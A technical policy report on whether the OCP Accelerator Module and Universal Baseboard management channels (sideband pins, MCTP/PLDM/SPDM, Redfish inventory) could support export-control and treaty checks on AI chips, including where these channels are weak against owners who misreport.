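# OCP Accelerator Module and Universal Baseboard standards as a management path to AI chips

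## What are OAM and UBB, and what would it mean to govern AI chips through them?

The OCP Accelerator Module (OAM) and the Universal Baseboard (UBB) are open hardware standards for fitting AI accelerators into servers. An accelerator is a chip built for AI or scientific computing, such as a graphics processor (GPU) or Intel's Gaudi. OAM sets the size, power supply and connectors of a plug-in module that carries one or more of these chips. UBB covers the board that holds the modules (usually eight), powers them, and links them to each other and to the host server. The Open Compute Project (OCP), through which technology companies share hardware designs, publishes both standards.

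The standards also define how a small management computer in the server reads each module's temperatures, installs new firmware (the low-level software stored on a device) and checks that the module is genuine. Companies that run large data centres wanted this so that they could manage accelerators from several makers in the same way. Governments and researchers are looking for ways to confirm where exported AI chips are and what their owners do with them, and these management channels are an obvious candidate because they already run to each chip.

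### Eight modules on a board

A module is a flat card about the size of a paperback, with the accelerator on top and two wide connectors underneath. Four long screws fasten the module and the heatsink above it to a plate below the baseboard. In the usual layout, eight modules sit in two rows of four, with one row turned 180 degrees from the other. Facebook's *Sharing a common form factor for accelerator modules*, which introduced the design to the public, calculates that a board 416 mm wide could carry eight modules and still fit a standard 19-inch rack. Each module has one or two fast links to the host and up to seven to other modules, enough to connect all eight directly to one another.

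Accelerators had mostly come on PCIe cards, the format used for desktop graphics cards. Servers already had PCIe slots, so this was the quick way to bring a chip to market. The format suits a chip that works alone, but training a large AI model spreads the work over many chips that exchange data constantly, and a PCIe card has no good route to the card next to it. Engineers had to add connectors and cables between cards, and Facebook listed the resulting problems: signals weakened between chip and connector, the cabling limited which chips could be connected directly, servicing got harder, and the cables obstructed the air that cooled the chips. A module that plugs flat into a board instead sends all this traffic through its connectors and across the board.

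There was also a commercial reason for a common module and board, which would let a newcomer's chip go into an existing server. When the Open Compute Project set up its accelerator group in 2019, it estimated that integrating a new accelerator into the proprietary systems of the day took about 6 to 12 months. A buyer facing that delay tends to stay with its current supplier.

### From a 2018 draft to r2.0

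Whitney Zhao, a hardware engineer at Facebook, wrote the first draft of the OAM specification in June 2018. Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu gave the specification to the Open Compute Project (OCP) in March 2019. By then the collaborators included most of the industry, with Google, Alibaba and Tencent among the buyers and Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Qualcomm, Graphcore and Huawei among the chip designers. OCP formed a sub-project, Open Accelerator Infrastructure, to extend the work from the module to the baseboard and the chassis. OCP keeps a dated list of later developments.

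| Date | Specification | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | OAM 1.0 | First full version, for modules of up to 700 watts |
| June 2020 | UBB 1.0 | First full baseboard specification |
| July 2020 | OAM 1.1 | Management and security requirements |
| February 2022 | OAM 1.5 and UBB 1.5 | On the module, faster links and a revised connector |
| May 2022 | Nvidia's HGX specification | Physical description of Nvidia's own eight-GPU board |
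| September 2023 | OAM r2.0, UBB r2.0 and an expansion module | In the OAM draft of that March, up to 1,000 watts and a slightly longer card |

Version 1.1 matters most for governance because it rewrote the chapter on management. Zhao, Jin and colleagues' *OCP Accelerator Module Design Specification v1.0* had covered management in less than three pages. A controller could read the module's sensors and internal registers with an older set of commands, and each supplier was to provide its own tool for updating firmware from outside the host. The Open Compute Project's *OCP Accelerator Module (OAM) Design Specification v1.5* (2022) contains a fuller version of the chapter, with standard messages for sensors, inventory and updates, and a security section that requires the module to refuse unsigned firmware.

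Most large cloud companies already designed their AI servers around Nvidia's HGX board, which carries eight of its own GPU modules. According to the Open Compute Project's *NVIDIA Contributes H100 Tensor Core-based HGX Baseboard Physical Spec*, Nvidia contributed the physical specification of the H100 version, a list and map of the board's input and output pins, and drawings. The OCP group then planned to bring UBB 2.0 as close to HGX as it could in dimensions, power delivery, host connections and management interfaces, so that a server maker could use the same chassis for Nvidia's board and a rival's. This convergence is real but limited to boards and pins, and Nvidia's package contained no firmware. The licence of the Open Compute Project's *OCP Accelerator Module (OAM) Base Specification r2.0 v0.75*, the draft of March 2023, lists seventeen names, including AMD, Intel, Meta, Baidu, Broadcom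 and Graphcore, but not Nvidia.

Two product lines show the standards in use:

- AMD Instinct: the MI350X platform, which AMD launched in June 2025, puts eight OAMs on a board compatible with UBB 2.0.
- Intel Gaudi: Intel's *Habana Deep Learning Solutions Support OCP OAM Specification* (2022) describes the Gaudi2 as an OAM 1.1 module, with eight-module servers from Wiwynn, Supermicro and Inspur.

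Work in the OCP group slowed after r2.0, as its Open Compute Project's *OCP-SVR-OAI-Open_Accelerator_Infrastructure* (2024) page acknowledges.

### Two controllers, and two ways to reach a chip

Nearly every server contains a baseboard management controller, or server BMC, a small separate computer that monitors temperatures, controls fans and power, and lets an administrator manage the machine remotely. Dropbox's *RunBMC OCP hardware spec solves data center BMC pain points* calls this out-of-band management. The controller does not depend on the host's operating system, so it still works when that system has crashed. In-band management goes through the host's operating system. To update an accelerator's firmware in-band, an operator logs in to the server and runs the supplier's program. For an out-of-band update, the operator sends the new firmware to the BMC, which passes it to the accelerator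 over low-speed "sideband" wires, separate from the links that carry an AI job's data.

The "baseboard" in BMC is the server's main board, not the UBB. A UBB is complex enough to need a second controller for itself, which Blocker, Bodner and colleagues call the UBBMC in *OCP GPU & Accelerator Management Interfaces* and AMD calls the SMC. This report uses "baseboard controller" for both. The baseboard controller collects readings from the eight modules and presents them to the rest of the server.

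OCP specifies the design of the module and the board and which protocols they must support. DMTF, an industry body that writes standards for managing computers, defines the protocols, four of which are relevant here. MCTP is the transport protocol that carries management messages between components inside a machine. PLDM is a set of messages, usually sent over MCTP, for sensors, inventory and firmware updates. SPDM lets a device prove its identity and report signed measurements of the firmware it is running, which is called attestation. Redfish is a web interface through which management software on the network communicates with a server BMC or a baseboard controller.

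This work began for business reasons, not as a tool of regulation. Blocker and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, complain that GPU management lacks a standard, so every new design takes cloud companies a good deal of time and effort, and suppliers have to meet differing demands from their customers. Converge Digest's *OCP Targets Standard for GPU Management* reported that Microsoft had announced a joint effort on the problem with AMD, Google, Meta and Nvidia. AMD and Nvidia, the two largest rivals in AI chips, and Microsoft, Google and Meta, three of their biggest customers, had a business reason to agree on how a controller queries an accelerator. The joint effort does not establish how closely each maker's own design follows the shared specification.

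### What counts as a governance check

A governance check is a test or limit that someone other than the owner relies on, such as a regulator, an exporter, or another state that has signed a treaty. It may use the same data as routine maintenance. A data-centre operator looks up a serial number to find a failed part, and an export inspector looks up the same number to check whether the chip is still where the licence says it should be. Unlike the operator, the inspector has to consider that someone may be deliberately giving them false information.

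Five kinds of check are candidates for OAM and UBB hardware.

- Identity: is this the chip in the exporter's records? Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe an American indictment that shows why a label is weak evidence. Prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle servers to China and set out dummy machines, with the maker's labels and serial-number stickers, for inspectors to find. A chip that signs a message with its own secret key is much harder to fake.
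- Firmware integrity: is the chip running the firmware its maker signed? This one supports the others, since altered firmware could report a false temperature, a false operation count or a false identity.
- Location: is the chip in the country, or the building, where it is supposed to be?
- Usage: how much computing has the chip done, and perhaps of what sort? The EU's AI Act attaches duties to models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that neither the EU, the United States nor Britain has an independent technical means of confirming the figures developers report.
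- Limits or shutdown: can an outside party cap the chip's speed, make it depend on a licence that expires, or turn it off?

The first four produce information that somebody still has to act on. The last acts on the chip directly, so it is more attractive to a treaty drafter and more alarming to a customer.

### Where the idea comes from

The term "on-chip governance" comes from *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute. The report argues that export controls must be far-reaching to work at all, but that far-reaching controls reduce American firms' sales and give foreign buyers a reason to build supply chains without American parts. It suggests that narrower controls might be possible if chips could show that they were being used acceptably. The report recommends that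 the US standards agency NIST lead a government group on the subject and, according to IAPS's summary, also titled *Secure, Governable Chips*, that the Commerce Department give chip firms commercial reasons to improve security.

In the same month, the RAND Corporation published a report by Kulp and colleagues on a similar bargain, in which technical features would exempt a chip from export rules that otherwise covered it. Ansari cites the report for the fact that Nvidia's H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses, traffic on its links and power use. A licence could in principle set maximum values for these counters.

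Later proposals called for new silicon. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a three-part study for the British research agency ARIA, proposes putting a second processor beside the AI chip, inside a tamper-proof enclosure. This "guarantee processor" would have access to every instruction and all data going in and out. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expected it to be most useful between states, where it could back up claims about what a chip had done and would do. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) instead proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which checks for a current authorisation. According to Ansari, each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, and 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100.

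The treaty literature relies heavily on such devices. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, sorted the policies in eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations, four include verification on the chip itself, four include kill switches, and three include licences enforced by firmware. Much of this hardware does not exist. Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for feasibility and found that those a treaty needs most, such as tamper-resistant counting of operations, are the least mature. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) also describes the enforcement ideas in particular as mostly policy proposals, not designs an engineer could build.

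### Why the existing channels appeal

The main reason is time. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip mechanisms, and that the new chips would take another four years to spread widely enough. On those figures, if work began at the end of 2026, the chips would be widespread enough between 2032 and 2034. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI that puts the number of existing frontier AI chips at 20.2 million. A guarantee processor does not help govern those chips.

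OAM modules already have a management channel that carries a serial number, a firmware version and power readings, and can deliver signed firmware. The channel works without the host's operating system, so a check that used it would not depend on the customer's software. It also reveals less than an inspector would see in the data hall, and far less than access to the model being trained would. The worked examples in the governance papers mostly use Nvidia's H100. OAM and UBB could provide a counterpart for chips from AMD, Intel and others, with one set of protocols instead of a separate arrangement for each maker.

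Avellar and Grunewald make the strongest practical case for starting with what chips can already do. They looked only for methods that could be working in about a year. One method estimates a chip's location by timing its signed replies to servers at known places. They expect manufacturers such as Nvidia or AMD to add it through a firmware update, at a development cost of under $1 million. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) is more pessimistic about this method. It argues that nobody can add it to a chip in the field unless certain firmware is already in place, and that many types of deployed chip will stay out of reach for as long as they are in service. The two positions are close, because both depend on whether a given chip left the factory with its own secret key and a secure way to accept new firmware. OAM 1.5 requires signed firmware but only recommends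 attestation, so a module can meet the specification without having a key to sign its replies.

The other difficulty is that the channels were designed for the server's owner. In the scheme of Blocker and colleagues, the server BMC manages attestation by sending requests and receiving the signed replies. This suits a cloud operator checking its own machines, but a regulator would have to send its requests through a computer that the regulated company controls. A signature can stop that company from altering a reply unnoticed, but it cannot make the company forward the request, and a plain temperature or power reading may not be signed at all. Ansari warns that even the H100's counters were built for debugging and are accessible to firmware, which makes them the weakest option against an owner determined to cheat.

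## Which wires and signals connect the baseboard to each accelerator?

All of a module's electrical connections go through the two connectors on its underside, which have 688 contacts each. In r2.0, 634 of those 1,376 contacts are ground, 512 belong to the fast data links and 100 carry the main 48-volt supply. The dedicated management ports use only 25. About thirty more contacts are simple control wires, which signal with a high or low voltage.

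The r2.0 details below come from the March 2023 draft in the Open Compute Project's *Open Accelerator Infrastructure (OAI)* series, and individual pins may have changed before the final version.

### The management ports

| Port | Direction, from the module's side | Purpose | Status in r2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMBus/I2C/I3C port on which the module responds | Clock in, data both ways, alert out | Everyday management messages | Required |
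| SMBus/I2C/I3C port that the module drives | Clock out, data both ways | Reading the baseboard's identity record; links beyond the board | Optional, but required for these two uses |
| Primary JTAG | Four wires in, one out | Copying out registers and memory; debugging | Required |
| Secondary JTAG | Four wires in, one out | As above, at 3.3 volts | Optional |
| UART | One wire in, one out | Text console at 115,200 bits per second | Optional |
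| PCIe | 16 pairs of wires each way | The host's data link, which can also carry MCTP | Optional for management |
| Module-to-module management links | Two links, each with one pair in and one out | Each maker decides | Optional |

SMBus and I2C are closely related buses that use two wires, one for a clock signal and one for data, and several chips can share the pair. The port on which the module responds is the main sideband channel, and any controller that manages modules from different makers would rely on it. A third wire lets the module alert the controller, so the controller does not have to keep polling it.

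The specification lists 1 MHz as the preferred clock speed. SMBus needs nine clock cycles per byte, so the port can transfer at most about 110 kilobytes per second. That is plenty for temperatures, serial numbers and signatures. A 10-megabyte firmware file would take at least a minute and a half, and sending it to eight modules in turn over one shared bus would take at least 12 minutes. I3C is a newer, faster two-wire bus, and r2.0 marks both two-wire ports as compatible with it.

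Eight identical modules on a shared bus also need eight different addresses. The specification lists SMBus's address resolution protocol, which lets a controller assign them. When MCTP runs over SMBus, the specification also requires the controller to be able to both start and receive transfers. The sender of an MCTP message always starts the transfer, so a module must take control of the bus to reply to a request.

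Chips from different makers use different voltages for their low-speed signals, from 1.2 to 3.3 volts. The standard therefore has each module supply its own reference voltage to the baseboard, and the board's circuits use it for those wires. A common board would be hard to build without this reference. The main SMBus port always runs at 3.3 volts.

JTAG is a test interface that gives far deeper access than the other ports. An engineer can use it to stop a chip, read its memory and change what it does next. A module must have the primary JTAG port, but both version 1.5 and r2.0 require the maker to disable such "intrusive" debugging for remote access. Only physical access or a cryptographically authorised token may turn it back on. The rule protects a cloud company against remote attackers more than it restricts the company itself, which has physical access to the machine.

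PCIe carries management messages much faster than I2C or I3C, but it sends them over the data link that the host also uses. Blocker and colleagues, writing about accelerators on ordinary PCIe cards, require that the host's discovery of its PCIe devices not disturb I2C or I3C traffic. These slower wires remain useful because messages sent over them do not have to wait for the host.

The module-to-module links are the least standardised. Versions 1.0 and 1.5 show them as a ring, with link 0 of each module wired to link 1 of the next. Both versions let the maker decide what the links carry. The r2.0 draft keeps the pins but omits the ring diagram.

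None of this, including the sensor interface, works unless the server is fully on, because the baseboard supplies main power to the module only in that state. The sideband channel does not depend on the host's operating system.

### Power, reset and shutdown

The control wires come into play before any message can pass. A "#" at the end of a signal's name means that a low voltage activates it. At start-up, the baseboard and module go through a fixed sequence:

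1. The baseboard brings its supply voltages within range and raises HOST_PWRGD ("host power good").
2. HOST_PWRGD enables the voltage regulators on the module. As the module's internal voltages rise, the baseboard starts the reference clocks.
3. Once those voltages are within range, the module raises MODULE_PWRGD.
4. At least 100 milliseconds later, the baseboard releases PERST#, the reset wire, and the accelerator can start.
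5. A board that uses the optional WARMRST# releases it at the same time as PERST# or later.

HOST_PWRGD effectively turns the module on and off. If the host and the baseboard are in separate enclosures, the signal comes from the baseboard's own power supply circuits, so the host computer need not be involved. PERST# stops the module from running without cutting its power.

Two signals reduce power without stopping the chip. PWRBRK# ("power brake") is an emergency signal that the standard borrows from PCIe cards. Version 1.5 gives an example: when the supply falls below 44 volts, the baseboard can activate PWRBRK# so that the module keeps running at lower power. PWRRDT# uses two wires to select one of four levels: normal power, a first reduction, a second reduction and the maximum reduction. The specification defines the code for each level but not the number of watts, which each product's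 documentation must supply, so the same setting could reduce power by different amounts on different makers' chips.

THERMTRIP# runs from the module to the baseboard and reports dangerous overheating. The module must shut down all its internal power supplies, and the baseboard must stop the clocks, disconnect its control signals and cut the power to the module. The module keeps the signal active until the baseboard has switched the module's power off and on again, so cooling down briefly does not clear the fault.

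These are the most completely defined of the control signals, because a mistake could destroy expensive hardware. They are also bare voltages, so a low level on PWRBRK# has the same effect whether a safety circuit, an administrator or an intruder caused it. This matters if a regulator wants to enforce rules by controlling power.

### Recovery, factory and debug pins

FW_RECOVERY# makes the module start in a firmware recovery mode. The pin description specifies little beyond the voltage that selects this mode. The security chapter requires the module to be able to restore damaged firmware, but each maker decides how the pin fits into that process.

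The description of MANF_MODE# is even vaguer. A low voltage on this pin puts the module into "manufacturing mode", but the specification does not define what the mode permits. Chip makers often use such modes to write serial numbers and keys into a new device, so anyone relying on a module's identity would need to know whether the pin still has any effect after the module leaves the factory. TEST_MODE# has a narrower purpose, electrical compliance testing. Another fifteen optional pins, TEST0 to TEST14, have no description.

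Two more pins govern access to JTAG. SCALE_DEBUG_EN is an output from the module that, when high, cuts off the baseboard's route to the JTAG port. In version 1.5, a resistor on the baseboard holds the wire high by default, which should keep that route closed unless the module opens it. DEBUG_PORT_PRSNT# is an input that tells the module whether the baseboard has a debug port. Version 1.5 also describes it as a security measure for disabling intrusive debugging. The r2.0 draft describes the pin only as a notification, though the draft's general rule against remote debugging still applies.

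### Presence and slot number

Each connector has a presence pin, which the module ties to ground through a 1,000-ohm resistor. In version 1.5, the baseboard connects the other end of this circuit to the management chip's standby supply. This supply stays on when the main power is off, so a controller can still detect that a slot is occupied. Because the controller detects only the resistor, it cannot distinguish a module from a dummy card with the same resistor until someone turns the main power on.

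Five MODULE_ID pins give the module its slot number. The baseboard grounds a pin for a 0 and leaves it unconnected for a 1, so the five pins can encode 32 different numbers. For boards with eight modules, the specification prescribes which position gets which number, so that a technician who reads "module 5" in an error log can find the right one. A module that moves to another slot takes that slot's number. The number identifies a module's position only within its own baseboard.

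A similar set of five pins, LINK_CONFIG, describes how the baseboard connects the modules to one another and whether the host link uses PCIe.

### What changed between versions

The SMBus port and primary JTAG have been compulsory since 1.0. Much of the rest became less strict.

| Signal or port | 1.0 | 1.5 | r2.0 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMBus port on which the module responds | Required | Required | Required; compatible with I3C |
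| Its alert wire | Required | Optional | Not marked |
| UART | Required | Optional | Optional |
| Module-to-module links | Required for some accelerators | Optional | Optional |
| PWRBRK# | Required | Required | Not marked |
| PWRRDT# | Required | Optional | Not marked |
| FW_RECOVERY# | Required | Optional | Not marked |
| SCALE_DEBUG_EN | Required | Optional | Not marked |
| MANF_MODE# | Optional | Optional | Not marked |

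In Zhao and colleagues' version 1.0, a module had to provide a staged power-reduction input and a recovery pin, and the controller communicated with it through older IPMI and SMBus commands. By version 1.5, the Open Compute Project had added MCTP, tightening the messaging rules, and made both pins optional. Version 1.5 modules will therefore have more in common for a tool that depends on messages than for one that depends on particular control wires.

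Some entries are "not marked" because the r2.0 draft's pin list drops the required-or-optional column and labels only some pins as optional. PWRRDT# might therefore be required again, or its status may just have been left out. The r2.0 list seems to be based on the 1.0 list, because it uses "motherboard" in several places where version 1.1 had changed it to "baseboard", and it lacks the resistor values added since 1.0. A board designer would also need the detailed pin map, which is in a separate spreadsheet.

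Apart from I3C, most of r2.0's additions concern power. The number of 48-volt contacts rose from 16 to 100, now spread over both connectors, and the 12-volt supply became optional. Earlier versions had also allowed modules that ran mainly on 12 volts. The draft removes 14 pins that controlled sockets for external cables, and moves THERMTRIP# and the two debug signals from one connector to the other.

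A module built for 1.5 also cannot plug into an r2.0 board, because the distance between the two connectors grew from 102 to 107 mm. Both kinds of module are in use, so an inspector with test equipment for r2.0 sockets could not plug in Intel's Gaudi2, which follows OAM 1.1. Management messaging is more compatible across the generations than the hardware is, because versions 1.5 and r2.0 both support MCTP over SMBus.

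### From the module to the rest of the server

The module specification mostly covers signals only up to the connector. The baseboard should connect each signal to whatever circuits its features require, but the specification does not prescribe a route from there to the host. It refers to "a management controller or baseboard management controller" at the far end of the sideband wires but does not specify which board that controller is on.

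An Open Compute Project meeting agenda from early 2023 lists updates to both the OAM and UBB base specifications, due to go to review on 3 March. The rules for the route to the host may not all be in the UBB document, since the Open Compute Project's *Open Accelerator Infrastructure* page divides the project's scope into nine parts, with separate ones for the host interface, power distribution, expansion beyond the UBB, and security and control.

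The module specification requires the board to supply power in the right order, start the clocks, set the slot numbers, release the reset and cut the power after a thermal alarm. Fairly simple logic could do all of this, so these requirements don't prove that a UBB must carry a management processor.

Blocker and colleagues say most clearly that the baseboard should have a controller, in a document that covers UBB designs but is not part of the UBB specification. Their controller would offer Redfish over a network connection for most purposes, and MCTP and PLDM over I2C or I3C for readings that the server needs often, such as the temperatures that set fan speeds. The document, at version 0.5, is good evidence of what large buyers expect, but it does not show that a board without a controller would fail to comply with UBB.

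A server maker could therefore arrange the wiring in at least two ways. Without a baseboard controller, the board could pass each module's SMBus wires to the server BMC. With one, the modules' wires would normally end at that controller, and the server BMC would receive information about the accelerators largely through it. In some servers, the server BMC is on a plug-in card. The Open Compute Project's *Server* page describes a standard, the Data Center Secure Control Module, that puts a server's management and security hardware behind a connector with fixed pins.

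The choice affects who can query a chip directly. In Blocker and colleagues' design, the server BMC sends attestation requests through the baseboard controller's Redfish interface. This adds a second computer, and if its firmware were faulty or altered, it could block an inspector's request before it reached the accelerator.

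## What can a management controller read from each accelerator?

A controller that follows the standards can read an accelerator's temperature, power use, error states, serial number and firmware version. Four protocol layers carry those values from the chip to an administrator's screen.

### Four layers of protocol

SMBus or I3C is the bottom layer. It moves bytes along the wires and does not define what they mean.

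Next is MCTP, which gives every device an address, called an endpoint ID, and splits long messages into packets that the receiving device puts back together. DMTF's *Platform Management Communications Infrastructure (PMCI)* (2024), a presentation on how OCP uses these standards, compares MCTP to TCP/IP, the protocols that carry internet traffic. Each message has a type number, so a single port can carry PLDM, SPDM and a maker's own commands. DMTF has published versions of MCTP for SMBus, I3C, PCIe and USB connections.

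PLDM defines what the data means, and DMTF divides it into numbered types: Type 0 for finding out what a device supports, Type 2 for sensors and controls, Type 4 for inventory and Type 5 for firmware updates. For monitoring, the device holds platform descriptor records (PDRs). A sensor's record gives the sensor's number, its unit of measurement and the component it belongs to. Software written for one maker's chip can therefore find the sensors on another's without a list prepared in advance.

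The older alternative is IPMI, a set of server management commands that many machines still use. *PLDM stack on OpenBMC* (Kodihalli, 2019) proposed PLDM for OpenBMC, open-source firmware for server BMCs, because IPMI allowed only a limited number of sensors and had no general way to control a device.

Redfish is the top layer. A program on the network sends a request to a web address and receives text with named values, so it doesn't have to use MCTP or PLDM. In Intel's *Redfish Data Model for Gaudi 3*, for example, a request for a module's assembly record returns its name and serial number.

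### One temperature reading, step by step

Blocker and colleagues describe most of the sequence a controller would use to read one GPU's temperature. *Board Management Controller (BMC) Proxy Driver*, which documents management software from Xilinx (now owned by AMD), gives the command codes. The numbering restarts for each message type, so two message types can use the same code.

1. **Find the device.** A device that supports SMBus discovery first responds at a default address, 0x61 in Xilinx's *DMTF Implementation*. The controller can then give each device on the bus an address of its own.
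2. **Assign an endpoint ID.** The controller sends Set Endpoint ID (0x01) with the number that the device will use for MCTP messages.
3. **Ask for the message types.** The reply to Get Message Type Support (0x05) should include PLDM, and SPDM if the device can prove its identity. Blocker and colleagues put that identity check here, before any sensor reading.
4. **Ask which parts of PLDM the device supports.** GetPLDMTypes (0x04) returns the types and GetPLDMCommands (0x05) the commands within each.
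5. **Learn the sensors.** GetPDRRepositoryInfo (0x50) returns the size of the set of descriptor records, and GetPDR (0x51) fetches them. In an example from Blocker and colleagues, one record describes sensor 10 as a temperature sensor in degrees Celsius that belongs to GPU 1. Another assigns sensor 20 to the chip that links the GPUs.
6. **Read the value.** The controller sends GetSensorReading (0x11) for sensor 10. The device returns the present value and the state of the sensor.
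7. **Publish it.** The controller puts the value in its Redfish data, under the entry for that module, where other software can request it.

The first five steps happen after a start-up or a reset of the BMC. After that, the controller only has to repeat the last two. Blocker and colleagues want a device to be ready for discovery within 60 seconds of power-on, and they expect discovery to typically finish before the host's operating system has booted.

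Repeated sensor reads use little of the bus's capacity. A request and its reply total roughly 40 bytes, so reading ten sensors on each of eight modules once per second would use about 3% of a 1 MHz SMBus.

Endpoint IDs don't identify a particular chip, because the controller assigns them. MCTP has a command that returns a permanent unique identifier, but Blocker and colleagues require it only for devices that connect to more than one bus.

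What the server BMC can read also depends on the device's firmware. On Xilinx's Alveo cards, a small controller stores the latest sensor values and sends them when the server BMC requests them. Tenstorrent, another AI chip company, describes a similar arrangement in its *PLDM Service*. Software on the device builds the descriptor records at start-up from a list the maker wrote, so the server BMC can read only the sensors the maker chose to list.

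### What OAM r2.0 requires

The management chapter in the Open Compute Project's r2.0 draft uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

| Subject | Status | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor discovery | Shall | Through IPMI or PLDM |
| Accuracy of voltage, current and power readings | Should | Within ±2% |
| Accuracy of temperature readings | Should | Within ±3°C |
| Error reporting | Shall | Through PLDM |
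| Thresholds, error counts and error sources | Shall | Open to the controller through PLDM over MCTP |
| Inventory | Shall | Through PLDM's inventory messages |
| Start-up results for memory, PCIe and module links | Shall | Status and signal margins |

The sensor interface works only while the server is fully on, so a gap in the readings could just mean someone shut the server down.

A module could use IPMI instead of PLDM for sensor discovery, but it would still need PLDM for errors, inventory and firmware updates. A tool that manages several makers' modules could therefore reasonably expect PLDM support, though it might have to use IPMI to read temperatures.

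A management controller can rely on less from the sensors themselves. The chapter calls it "crucial" that a controller can read voltage, current or power, and temperature, but the cross-reference to the full list of sensors is broken, and no table appears there. The chapter also sets no reading rate. Its accuracy figures are only recommendations, so a module whose power readings were off by 10% would still comply. At 1,000 watts, even the recommended ±2% allows an error of up to 20 watts per module.

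For error reporting, the draft lists state sensors for the module's overall health, memory errors, errors on the link to the host, device health, events on the links between modules and events on links that leave the board. Makers can add others. Each maker may use its own definition for the overall health sensor, so "critical" could mean different things on two makers' modules. The maker also specifies how a controller gets access to the error data.

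The start-up results come from link training, in which memory and data links adjust their signals when they start. This is unrelated to training AI models. The system must be able to read whether the adjustment worked and how much margin is left.

### The inventory fields

PLDM calls inventory "FRU data", after "field-replaceable unit", a part that a technician can swap on site. The r2.0 draft lists 19 fields:

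- **The part:** manufacturer, manufacturing date, product name, part number, serial number, FRU ID, version and asset tag.
- **The firmware:** firmware version.
- **The design:** OAM specification version, input power mode, thermal design power (the heat that the cooling system must be able to remove) and link speed.
- **Custom data:** six fields, numbered 1 to 6, with no defined content.

A common tool could use the design fields to work out which generation of the standard a module follows. The custom fields could conveniently hold an export licence number or a similar record. However, the draft does not define who may write to them or require the module to sign any of the 19 fields, so an entry there would work like a label on the case. The firmware version is also only a value that the module reports, unlike a signed SPDM measurement of the firmware itself.

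The draft leaves the remarks column blank for every field, so it does not settle which fields a maker must fill in. Blocker and colleagues set stricter requirements for a second store of inventory data, a small rewritable memory chip (an EEPROM) on each accelerator card or baseboard. It must hold valid entries for the maker, product name, part number and serial number of both the circuit board and the whole product. The manufacturing date and product version are optional. On a UBB, this chip describes the baseboard, so a controller still has to get the eight modules' serial numbers through PLDM or Redfish.

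### A power sensor may report an estimate

PLDM standardises the form of a descriptor record, but two makers could still describe similar chips quite differently. Blocker and colleagues listed a DMTF document on this problem as work in progress. DMTF published the first version in June 2023 and an update, *PLDM Accelerator Modeling*, in September 2024. Its editors came from Dell and Intel, with contributors from AMD, Nvidia, Meta, Broadcom, Lenovo and the chip start-up Groq, among others.

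The model arranges an accelerator card as a hierarchy, with the card at the top and its accelerators and memory below. "Card" here covers various physical formats. Sensors can report temperature, power, voltage, clock speed and counts of memory errors. A combined state sensor can also signal that the accelerator's firmware version has changed, which would be useful to anyone monitoring firmware. The signal means only that programming has finished. Whether the new firmware is already running at that point depends on the device.

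DMTF classifies the document as informative, so nobody has to follow it, and manufacturers that do may still omit sensors. The r2.0 draft cites DMTF's general monitoring specification but does not mention the accelerator model.

The rule on power is the most likely to mislead a regulator. An accelerator that cannot measure its power accurately in real time may report its estimated maximum instead. A controller could then read 700 watts from an idle chip, and the maker would still have followed the model. OAM recommends accuracy of ±2%, which suggests real measurement but does not require it. Anyone using power as evidence of activity would have to check whether each product measures it or reports an estimate.

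PLDM gives each kind of component a code number, and the OCP and DMTF documents also use different codes for a GPU. The OCP document, by Blocker and colleagues, uses 135, the code for a processor, while DMTF's model uses 149, the code for an accelerator. Software that looked only for 149 would find no accelerators on a card built to the OCP document. This is easy to fix in code if the programmer knows about both numbers.

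On a module with several accelerator chips, one chip may report for all of them, or each may appear to the controller as a separate device with its own set of records. PLDM has no way to link records across devices, so DMTF suggests matching them by the board's part number and serial number. A tool that skipped this step could miscount the modules.

DMTF is still extending PLDM. According to the 2024 presentation, updates to the monitoring specification added 64-bit sensor values, which would be needed for large running totals, such as a count of operations. At DMTF's October 2025 workshop, AMD and Arm engineers presented early work on structured sensors and on more compact descriptions of systems with many similar parts, because the existing records scale poorly as the numbers of cores and sensors grow.

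### A controller on the baseboard

The OCP document by Blocker and colleagues starts from what the customer's software needs. It sets separate requirements for UBBs and for "discrete" accelerators, meaning those on PCIe cards. Four of the document's six authors work at Nvidia.

With a discrete card, the server BMC carries out the above steps itself. With a UBB, the BMC relies mainly on the baseboard controller's Redfish interface, which also handles firmware updates. It reserves the sideband for urgent power and temperature readings. This two-level design makes sense because a web request takes more processing than a PLDM message of a few bytes.

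The document requires a discrete card to support one reading per second from sensors such as temperature and power. Performance counters would need to be read every few seconds, through messages that were not yet defined. The document gives no figure for the UBB sideband. One second is a fair guess at the intended rate, but it is not a requirement that a UBB could be tested against.

A discrete card must provide temperature and power readings for the card and each GPU, readings from their voltage regulators, total power for the card, and health states for every main component. Each sensor is required only if the hardware includes it. The list does not include clock speed or any measure of how busy the chip is.

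For a UBB, the Redfish data form a tree. One branch describes the board and each module, under labels such as "OAM_1". Other branches cover the processors and memory, the links between chips, firmware versions, event logs and a telemetry service that gathers readings into reports. Many entries have a "Location" property, which makers are asked to fill in. It gives a place inside the machine, such as "Backplane 3, Slot 4", so it can help a technician find a part but can't show an export inspector which country the machine is in.

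PLDM does not cover everything that makers want to report, and OCP accepts that private extensions are unavoidable. It defines a common header for these messages and leaves the contents to each maker. Google has published BMC code that uses an OCP accelerator-management header in this way. The code's list of values for an Nvidia GPU includes minimum and maximum power limits, base clock speeds and the rack slot number. A regulator might well want some of these values, but software written for Nvidia's messages could not interpret AMD's, even if both used the same header.

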